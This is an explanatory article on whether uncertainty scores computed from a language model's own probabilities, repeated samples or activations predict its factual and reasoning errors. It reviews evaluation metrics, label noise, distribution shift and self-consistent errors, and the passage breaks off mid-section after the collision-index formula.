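# Do internal self-monitoring scores predict external failures in AI systems?

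## What is a self-monitoring score, and when does it count as predicting failure?

A *self-monitoring score* is a number computed from an AI system's own outputs or internal states, without checking its answer against the world. Researchers study these scores as possible warning signs of error, because AI systems word wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and checking every answer is slow, expensive or impossible at the moment someone needs it. Developers want the scores so that a system can decline a question, look something up, ask the user for clarification or hand the case to a person. Most work on such scores concerns language models, which write text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and is called uncertainty quantification.

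Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of 159 papers, that there is no reference value for a model's uncertainty. Researchers instead compare an uncertainty score with something they can check, which in 146 of the papers is whether the answer was correct. Whether a score "predicts failure" therefore depends on the check and the intended use as much as on the score.

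### Four families of score

Suppose a user asks a language model where the composer George Frideric Handel was born, and the model answers "Leipzig" instead of Halle. What could a program have measured from the model before anyone checked the answer?

*Output uncertainty* comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Token entropy, −Σ p log p, is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Since every extra token shrinks it, researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead. Both measures take almost no extra computation, provided the operator can see the probabilities. An operator can also prompt the model for a confidence figure, or show it its own answer and read the probability it assigns to the word "True".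 Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) class these self-checks as a separate family in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*.

*Agreement across samples* can be measured from text alone, but it multiplies the compute needed for generation. If an operator draws ten answers and gets "Leipzig" six times, "Halle" twice, "Halle an der Saale" once and "London" once, the self-consistency of "Leipzig" is 0.6. To compute semantic entropy, the operator first groups the answers that mean the same thing, usually by having a second model judge whether each implies the other, and then takes the entropy over the groups. Here the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.90 in natural logarithms. If all ten samples had been "Leipzig", semantic entropy would have been zero but the answer would still have been wrong, which is called a self-consistent error.

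A *probe* works on activations, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations converted to a number between 0 and 1, trained on past answers already marked right or wrong. Running a probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer, but collecting the marked answers takes work, and the operator needs access to the model's internals. Liang and colleagues describe the choice between sampling and probing as a trade-off between the computation needed for sampling and the supervision and training needed for a probe.

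*Activation anomaly scores* also require access to the model's activations, but they don't need answers marked right or wrong. The operator records activations on trusted data and measures how far a new activation vector lies from them, for instance by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to the data's usual spread in that direction. A question about Handel may produce activations close to the trusted data even when the model's answer is wrong.

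### Failure and the check that defines it

A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly, but research on image classifiers long confused unfamiliarity with error. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) observed that researchers presented methods as detectors of a classifier's errors, then graded them on whether they could pick out images from another dataset. A classifier that separates apes from bears may well correctly label an ape of a breed it has never seen. If it does, flagging that image is a success for novelty detection but a false alarm for error detection. The paper argued for a failure label that is 1 exactly when the classifier's prediction differs from the true class.

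For systems that write text or carry out tasks, a *failure* is a wrong answer or failed task as judged by an external check, such as a reference answer, a test suite or a physical outcome. The check can also be wrong. Exact matching against the reference "Halle" marks "Halle an der Saale" as a failure. A test suite can pass a program that breaks on an untested input. A model judge, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference, makes mistakes and can give different verdicts on different runs. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as wrong. The grading instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) count answers like "Leipzig or Halle" as incorrect because they offer two candidates, and put refusals in a separate class.

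Most studies don't verify the checks they use to decide whether an output is correct. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 (91%) relied on software to judge correctness. Only 14 of those 61 compared the software's judgments with human ones.

### Ranking

The most common test of a score is whether it assigns higher risk to failures than to successes. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. If a score measures confidence instead of risk, its sign is flipped first. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, expresses AUROC as a count over every pair of a failure and a success, with one point when the failure has the higher risk score and half a point for a tie.

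For example, a model might assign risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers (failures) and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three correct ones (successes). The failure has the higher score in five of the six failure-success pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5.

Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the errors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. A classifier that used only the meanings of the greedy answer and twenty sampled ones reached 0.87. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.88, and adding activations to 0.91. All three figures are for the kind of question the classifiers were trained on.

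The *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR) measures ranking by its effect. One throws out answers from the riskiest downwards, tracks the average quality of those that remain, and averages over the whole process. The result is then put on a scale:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

Here A_random is the result of random discarding and A_oracle the result of perfect discarding. For the five answers above, the share of correct answers among those remaining is 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as answers are discarded one at a time, for a mean of 0.80. The mean would be 0.87 with perfect discarding and 0.60 with random discarding, so the PRR is about 0.75. A PRR of 0 means that discarding by the score is no better than discarding at random, and a negative PRR means that it is worse. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works with graded quality scores, which helps with summaries and other long answers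 that are partly right.

Mistakes in the check carry over into both numbers. Suppose the success scored 0.2 was the answer "Halle an der Saale", and exact matching marked it wrong. The failures would then have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the successes 0.5 and 0.3. Only three of the six failure-success pairs would be in order, so this one mislabelled answer would lower the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.5.

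In larger samples, the effect of mislabelling depends heavily on whether it is random. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives that, for balanced data, random errors in a fraction e/N of the labels shift an AUROC of A by about (e/N)·|2A − 1|. With a tenth of the labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.92 is measured as roughly 0.84, while a true 0.55 barely changes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) calls AUROC under random errors "noisy but unbiased". That seems right for the ranking of scores but too generous for their AUROC values, which move towards 0.5. The same paper shows that the ranking also becomes unreliable when the check's errors correlate with the score. It traces part of this correlation to answer length, which affects some scores and some checks.

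Ilia and Aziz measured how much automated checks distort results by collecting human verdicts on answers from four small open models and comparing seven scores under both kinds of grading. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the best score under human verdicts had an AUROC of 0.82 and the worst had 0.67. Under the poorest automated checks, the best score fell to an average of 0.71 and the worst rose to 0.96. Random mislabelling only pulls AUROC towards 0.5, so the errors behind that rise must have been correlated with the score. The individual figures are rough because each setting had about 100 answers, though resampling gave similar patterns. Exact matching was among the poor checks for another of the models, Llama 3.1 8B.

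*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found that model judges came closest to human judgement. In an audit of 100 answers in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the judge and human disagreed on under 6%. Even so, a comparison of scores that relies on one automated check deserves some suspicion. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that an author can raise a favoured method's ranking by choosing a check that suits it.

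### Probabilities and decisions

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers a model gives 80% confidence, 80% should be right. A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers and sixty are right, that bin has a gap of 0.20.

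Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If a model is right 70% of the time, a program that attaches "70%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, which is perfect calibration, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't help find the errors. Squaring a set of confidences between 0 and 1 preserves their order, and hence the AUROC, but distorts the probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) adds that ECE depends on the number of bins and where they are cut, enough to change which method scores best. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), avoids bins and rewards both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Of the 146 papers on correctness in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 81 report only ranking measures.

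Operators usually want to use the score to make better decisions. In *selective answering*, the system answers when its risk score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains or escalates the case to a person or a stronger system. Coverage (the share of questions answered) and the error rate among those answers describe the result. With a threshold of 0.35 in the five-answer example, the system withholds the answers scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, one of which is correct. The error rate falls from 40% to zero, and coverage falls from 100% to 40%.

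If a wrong answer costs twenty times as much as a human review, and the review always catches the error, escalating to a reviewer is worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds one in twenty. Setting the threshold this way requires calibrated probabilities; a high AUROC is not enough. It also requires a realistic estimate of the reviewer's error rate, since people make mistakes too. When failures are rare, most escalations can be false alarms even if the score ranks failures well.

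Adding 1 to every score in the example puts the failures at 1.9 and 1.4 and the successes at 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. The same five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But all five scores now exceed 0.35, so a system with that threshold would answer nothing.

### When the data change

A change of subject can add a constant to the scores, and this does more harm than the example suggests because real traffic mixes subjects. Suppose the original five answers concern history, and five more, with the same scores plus 1, concern arithmetic. Within each subject the AUROC is 0.83. In the pooled set, every arithmetic success scores higher than every history failure, 16 of the 24 success-failure pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

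In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested scores that measure how spread out a model's activations are and need no correctness labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prepared statements containing right and wrong numbers. For the largest errors, one score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words, but only 0.57 on all three together. The score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong statements. The researchers then removed the differences between subjects by comparing each statement with copies of itself in which the numbers were slightly altered. This raised the pooled AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The method suits numerical answers, but it is less clear how to slightly alter an answer such as a birthplace.

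*Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the data on which a model or score was fitted and the data on which it is used. A test on the same kind of data is *in distribution*, a test on another kind *out of distribution*. The term covers rather different events:

- A new topic: a probe fitted on questions about sport meets questions about composers.
- A new task: the model summarises documents where it used to answer questions.
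- A new language, in which even the same answer breaks into different tokens.
- A new answer length. A paragraph on Handel's life contains a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, and its sequence probability is tiny whatever its quality.
- A changed model. After further training or replacement, the probabilities and activations move although the questions have stayed the same.

A score's threshold can easily become inaccurate when the questions change. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds for 19 scores to catch a target share of errors, then measured how far the share caught on TriviaQA was from that target. For Llama 3 8B and the "True"-probability score, the average difference was 0.035 when the thresholds were chosen on other TriviaQA questions and 0.255 when they were chosen on school mathematics. For semantic entropy, the difference rose only from 0.035 to 0.073, so the loss of accuracy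 depends heavily on the score.

The failure rate can also change. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the science answers contained fabrications, compared with 2.5% of the commonsense answers. Thresholds tuned where fabrication was common had an F1 score (which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct) of 0.06 on the commonsense questions, about the same as flagging every answer.

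Moving the threshold or recalibrating on some labelled data from the new setting can, in principle, correct for changes in level and frequency. A change in the relation between score and error is worse, because adding a constant to the scores can't correct it. For example, a score may work on one set of trivia questions because the model's errors there concern obscure people, whose names it generates with low probability. On a set full of popular misconceptions, the wrong answers would be the high-probability ones, and the ranking could reverse.

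An in-distribution test cannot detect such a dependence, because the accidental sign and the error still occur together in that test. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a version of the calibration method built on token probabilities had a strong ECE in distribution but did worse than raw token probabilities after a shift between mathematics datasets. In-distribution results can also be a poor guide to how probes rank after a shift. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested probes in five settings, ranging from the same dataset to a single dataset of a different task. Two designs that tied at a PRR of 0.63 in distribution scored 0.46 and 0.17 after the mildest shift.

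## Does a model's output uncertainty rise when it is wrong?

On average, a model's output uncertainty rises when it is wrong, most clearly in short factual answers. The rise is weaker in long texts and in chains of reasoning, where it may last only a few tokens. For some wrong answers, uncertainty does not rise.

### Three scores from the same probabilities

If p_t(v) is the probability a language model gives to token v at step t, token entropy at that step is

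H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Suppose a model is completing "Handel was born in" and only "Leipzig", "Halle" and "London" have any noticeable probability. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy in natural logarithms is 0.39. If each is one third, the entropy is 1.10, the highest possible for three options. Entropy doesn't depend on which option has the 0.90, so it is the same whether the model gives that probability to "Leipzig", which is wrong, or "Halle", which is right. Entropy can therefore reveal errors only if models tend to spread their probability more widely when their most probable answer is wrong, which has to be tested by experiment.

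Entropy also rises where many continuations would be right. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. High entropy suggests missing knowledge after the first phrase but is normal after the second.

For an answer with tokens y_1 … y_n to a prompt x, sequence probability is

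P(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

If a 50-token sentence has 49 tokens with probability 0.99 and a wrong birthplace with probability 0.30, its sequence probability is 0.18. A correct 200-token paragraph with every token at 0.99 has a sequence probability of 0.13, so it looks riskier than the false sentence. The average log-probability per token ranks the two correctly, but by a small margin. It corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.967 for the false sentence and 0.990 for the correct paragraph. Perplexity, which many studies report, is the exponential of the negative of that average.

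The "P(True)" self-check uses the probability of a single word:

P(True) = p("True" | question, proposed answer, "Is this answer true or false?")

This requires one extra pass through the model, but the score no longer depends on how many ways the answer can be worded, since "Halle" and "Halle an der Saale" both lead to the same true-or-false question. The score still relies on the knowledge of the model that gave the answer.

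### From image classifiers to language models

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that a classifier's highest output probability (its softmax confidence) tends to be lower on examples it gets wrong than on those it gets right. The probabilities were often far too high, but comparing them still helped identify errors, and the score became a standard baseline. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates on images corrupted with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. As accuracy fell, the estimates also got worse for every method tested.

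In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the question to large language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They found that the models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. For free-form answers, they introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. According to Ahdritz and colleagues, these predictions stayed accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question and improved with model size.

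Later work has mostly narrowed these conclusions, though the finding that next-token probabilities are well calibrated has held up. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports that recalibrating 45 model checkpoints reduced their prediction loss by less than 0.34%. But good calibration alone doesn't make entropy good at ranking errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) reports a mean AUROC of only 0.59 for a model's own entropy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. In the threshold experiments by Bakman and colleagues, a P(True) cut-off chosen on mathematics problems missed its target badly on trivia.

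### Short answers and long texts

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared short and long answers from the same models. They had two open models from 2024 write long factual texts, and used a stronger model with web search to mark each name, date or citation as supported or fabricated. They then tested whether uncertainty was higher at the fabricated ones. These are the AUROCs for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a linear probe for comparison:

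| Test material | Token entropy | Perplexity | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Long factual texts | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

A likely reason for the drop from trivia to long texts is that long texts allow more correct continuations. A trivia question has one answer, but a paragraph on Handel could mention any of several cities next, so entropy is also high at many correct names. Dilution by surrounding text doesn't explain the drop, because Obeso and colleagues scored each name or date by its most uncertain token. Label errors lower the figures somewhat, since a human checker agreed with the automated labels in only 84% of 50 cases, but the probe still reached 0.87 on the same labels.

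With a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of correct items, entropy caught 55% of the larger model's errors on trivia, but only 30% of those in long factual texts and 24% of those in medical answers. Entropy performed best on trivia with the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, where its AUROC was 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's.

Some errors cannot be detected from a model's output probabilities. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the artificial task of copying strings of bits. The proof covers a wide class of Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If such a model copies ever longer strings of zeros with high confidence, then once the strings are long enough, changing the last zero to a one has almost no effect on its computation. The model still confidently outputs all zeros, which is now wrong.

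The paper mainly concerns perplexity measured on the correct string, which approaches the value for a perfect copy even though the model gets the last bit wrong. One of its bounds also applies to the model's own output. The wrong copy has high sequence probability as long as the uncertainty per token stays small relative to the length of the string. Tests on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, followed the predicted trend with some noise. These results show that output probabilities cannot reveal every error, but not how often confident errors occur in ordinary use.

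### Where reasoning goes wrong

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, so their uncertainty can be measured at many points along the way. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures it in solutions to competition mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers split each solution at blank lines and averaged the token entropies within each segment, which removes the effect of segment length. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each segment was valid, with human checks.

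Faulty segments had significantly higher mean entropy than valid ones (p < 0.001). Entropy also spiked at the step where a valid line of reasoning first went wrong. Over 85% of these first errors came in the first 30% of the working. The reasoning after the error was usually coherent but built on a false premise, and 43.5% of the failed solutions contained exactly one faulty segment. In over a fifth of the failures, at least one fresh attempt from the last valid step reached the right answer.

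This is evidence that entropy rises with error, but a difference in averages doesn't show how well entropy separates the two groups. With enough segments, even heavily overlapping distributions can have a statistically significant difference. Zhu and colleagues also use entropy in a program called GUARD. When the entropy at the start of a new step is higher than 90% of the earlier values in the same solution, GUARD tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Across eight benchmarks, GUARD raised the mean accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 59.8%. However, it also cuts off late reconsideration by a rule that doesn't use entropy, and without that rule accuracy was 53.0%, so the improvement can't be credited to entropy alone.

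If the first error tends to come early, a monitor might predict wrong answers better by using only the beginning of the model's working. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tested this on models from the small Qwen3.5-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. At every token they computed entropy and four related measures, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities. They took the mean and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the whole working. For each length, a simple classifier used the resulting ten numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

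Thoria and colleagues graded the predictions by PR-AUC, which summarises what share of alarms are real failures as the threshold moves. Random alarms would have a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate. The study covered 23 cases, each pairing a model with a benchmark or one of its difficulty levels. In 14 cases, an early part of the text predicted failure better than the whole text. They call these *committed failures*, in which the model settles on a wrong path early and the later tokens add only noise. They classed the other nine as *persistent uncertainty*, which builds up until the end, so the whole text should predict best. The expected direction held in 20 of the 23 cases.

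That count overstates the evidence. The researchers classed a case as committed when an early stretch had beaten the whole text, so all 14 successes in that group follow from the sorting. They also picked the best of up to six stretches, which tends to produce a positive difference even by chance. Only the other nine cases could easily have contradicted the prediction. Six of them agreed with it, and three were close to zero. In the committed cases, the early stretch's pooled advantage over the whole text was 0.013 in PR-AUC, and the interval for the difference included zero in at least nine of the 14.

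An early peak also has a simpler explanation. If entropy spikes briefly near the start, averaging over a longer text dilutes the spike, so the classifier does worse with more tokens whether or not the model has "committed" to anything. The "commitment point" also comes from a whole set of questions, so it does not show when any single answer went wrong.

Despite these objections, output uncertainty still predicts errors, but only modestly. Gemma 4 31B failed 43 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, so random alarms would score about 0.22. The uncertainty measures scored 0.40 on the whole text and 0.45 on the best early stretch. They are less useful when only the first few tokens are available. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), entropy combined with text length reached an AUROC of only 0.59 eight tokens into the reasoning, more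 than 0.21 below a probe on the model's activations at the same point.

### After the first fabrication

A brief spike matters less if the model makes most of its errors after the spike has passed. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that this is what happens in long factual texts, and that the danger which remains is invisible to the model. The argument starts by comparing the model with a stronger reference model reading the same text. Let p_M(x) be the model's probability for a candidate next token x and p_O(x) the reference's. Their disagreement is

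δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Now draw x at random from p_M. The mean of δ is Σ p_M(x) log [p_M(x) / p_O(x)], which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For any random quantity, the mean of the square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Hence

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the first term squared bias and the second risk. Bias is the average disagreement, and risk is how much it varies across the tokens the model might output. The KL divergence also equals H(p_M, p_O) − H(p_M), where H(p_M, p_O) is the average surprisal of the model's tokens under the reference and H(p_M) is the model's entropy.

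In the Handel example, if the model gives "Leipzig" a probability of 0.90, the reference gives "Halle" 0.90, and both give 0.05 to each of their other two options, then δ is 2.89 for "Leipzig", −2.89 for "Halle" and 0 for "London". The mean is 2.46, so the squared bias is 6.04. Adding the variance of 1.90 gives the mean squared disagreement of 7.94.

In the main experiment, four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote answers to open-ended factual prompts, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti aligned the texts at the first token of the first unsupported claim and used Qwen3-14B as the reference. Entropy, bias and risk all jumped at that token. The excess entropy then fell by half within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens, while risk, measured as the standard deviation of δ, took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall by half. Entropy also fell faster than risk when the reference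 was DeepSeek-V3, a model from another family, although the gap was smaller.

So the spike in risk does outlast the spike in entropy, but only by a few tokens. After the spikes, entropy stayed proportionally further above its starting level than risk did in all four models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy rose from 0.57 before the fabrication to 1.39 and settled at 0.63, while risk rose from 0.75 to 1.51 and settled at 0.82. In the smallest model, entropy settled 45% above its starting level, while risk returned exactly to where it started.

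Fabrications also tended to follow one another. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported one and 29% of the time after a supported one. The figures for the smallest model were 80% and 74%. The paper's title refers partly to this pattern, in which accuracy declines more steeply within an answer as models grow. Qwen3-32B still makes fewer errors than the smallest model. Based on the paper's estimates for the same kind of prompt, its error rate rises from about 11% at the start of an answer to 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rises from 63% to 72%.

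Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across repeated answers, misses the later fabrications in a run. It averaged 28 to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim (10,900 claims) than on the first in a run (2,858). This is a reason for caution when using the score on long texts, but the comparison included no supported claims, so it doesn't show how well the score detects errors. If supported claims scored even lower, semantic entropy could still do well at ranking errors above them.

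The scoring method may also explain part of the drop. It classed each of 25 separate answers to the original prompt as supporting, contradicting or not addressing the claim. The entropy is zero if all 25 support the claim, but also if none of them addresses it. Once an answer has gone wrong, its later claims may be so specific to it that no other answer mentions them. A low score would then be weak evidence that the model was confident.

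An intervention on six models gives better evidence that risk matters for later errors. A program adjusted the next-token probabilities at selected points to reduce the variance of δ without changing its mean. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%. Chakrabarti presents these figures as an upper limit because the program needed the stronger model running alongside it throughout, and because they come from the best setting found for each model.

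### Is the risk invisible to the model?

The paper says that the risk term "has no model-readable component", and concludes that detectors using only the model's probabilities cannot detect it. This is partly right, because no formula that uses p_M alone can calculate the risk. If the reference in the Handel example agreed with the model on every token, the risk would fall from 1.90 to zero, but the model's entropy would stay at 0.39.

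But a signal can correlate with something without determining it. The true birthplace isn't contained in p_M either, yet entropy still separates right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94. In Chakrabarti's own measurements, entropy and risk jump together at the first fabrication.

The algebra is also less one-sided than the paper suggests. Expanding the variance gives

Var[δ] = Var[log p_M] + Var[log p_O] − 2 Cov(log p_M, log p_O)

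The first term depends only on the model's own probabilities, as entropy does in the formula for bias. In the example, it is 0.75. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, δ can take only one value and the risk is zero for any reference. If that token is wrong, the error is entirely bias, so risk can't fully explain confident errors.

A model's activations might contain information that its final probabilities don't. Ahdritz and colleagues found early evidence of this in the 2023 model LLaMA 7B. A linear probe on its activations predicted whether a larger model would be confident about the next token, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles and 0.82 on computer code. Entropy scored 0.54 on the Wikipedia text, though the researchers had deliberately chosen tokens within a narrow band of entropy. Obeso and colleagues' results on long text also suggest that activations contain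 more information, since their probe found fabrications that entropy missed.

Neither study used a probe to predict the variance of δ, so it is still unknown whether the risk that follows a fabrication can be detected from activations. Training a probe to predict that variance could help answer this.

Detection is only moderate even with direct access to the reference. Chakrabarti's δ-based marker separated tokens in unsupported claims from those in supported ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. A second model can still add information the first one lacks. On MMLU, Gorbett raised the mean AUROC from 0.59 to 0.73 by measuring how unlikely the answer was under another model. Such a score is no longer self-monitoring, and it depends on the second model not sharing the first one's mistakes.

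## Does agreement among a model's own answers mean they are right?

Agreement among repeated answers is evidence that they are right, because a model that lacks a fact often gives a different wrong answer each time. Checking for agreement can't catch errors that the model repeats every time, and these seem to make up a larger share of all errors as models improve.

### From voting to semantic entropy

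Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and kept the most common final answer. If a_i is the answer from sample i, the vote picks

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

where 1[a_i = a] is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model, on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. The reasoning behind it was that correct solutions can take many routes but end at the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree. Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. The winner's share of the vote is a good confidence score only as far as the hypothesis holds.

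Counting votes works for numbers and option letters, but free-text answers rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy gets round this by counting meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question. Sample one more with almost no randomness, to serve as the answer that gets graded.
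2. Group the ten by meaning. Two answers share a group only if a second language model judges that each, read together with the question, implies the other.
3. Add up the sequence probabilities in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and take the entropy −Σ P(c) log P(c) over the groups c. If the operator can't see the probabilities, each group's share of the samples takes their place.

The ten Handel answers, with group shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats (units of natural logarithm). The entropy would be zero whether all ten answers were the correct "Halle" or the incorrect "Leipzig".

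The program can also group answers wrongly. Llama 2 70B gave both "1 October 1998" and "1998" as the launch date of a television service. The program put them in separate groups because "1998" doesn't imply the exact day, and so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.70 for a version of P(True). Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They were not trying to detect errors that a model learned from false training data, or systematic failures of reasoning. However, their test counted every wrong answer as a failure, so the 0.79 depends on how many errors of each type the models made.

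### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the two types separately. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples. If all 15 meant the same as the original answer, they labelled it a self-consistent error, and otherwise an inconsistent one. They then built two test sets for each model and dataset, with equal numbers of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. One contained only self-consistent errors, the other only inconsistent ones. The study covered four open models from 2024 and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of school science questions. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

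| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

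For semantic entropy, the drop in AUROC is almost inevitable. A wrong answer enters the self-consistent set only if 15 samples agree with it, so another ten from the same model will mostly agree too. Its entropy is then at or near zero, while some correct answers have slightly higher entropy because their samples varied. The errors therefore look slightly safer than the correct answers, which puts the AUROC below 0.5. The drop for the other three scores is more informative because the definition of the self-consistent set doesn't force it. Repeated errors also tend to resemble correct answers in their token probabilities and, to a lesser degree, in the model's activations.

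The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which gives less random answers than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "Leipzig" a probability of 0.8 and "Halle" 0.2, each as a single token. Ten samples would all be "Leipzig" 11% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "Leipzig" to 0.94, so ten samples would all be "Leipzig" 55% of the time. Some of the errors that were the same in every sample at 0.5 would probably have varied at 1.

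Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The overall AUROC is an average over errors, so it falls as self-consistent errors make up a larger share of them. Based on the table's two values for semantic entropy, it would be about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. Agreement can therefore get worse at separating errors from correct answers while the model gets better at the task. We can't tell from these nine models whether the trend continues in larger and newer ones.

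### Reasoning and the errors that remain

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how long reasoning affects a model's errors using Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a reasoning phase. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers fixed in training), so the comparison avoids the differences in size and training that exist between separate models. The experiment covered two sizes of Qwen3 and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. Including four other models used for comparison, it produced 74,944 samples.

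The main measure is a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples on one problem are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a,

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

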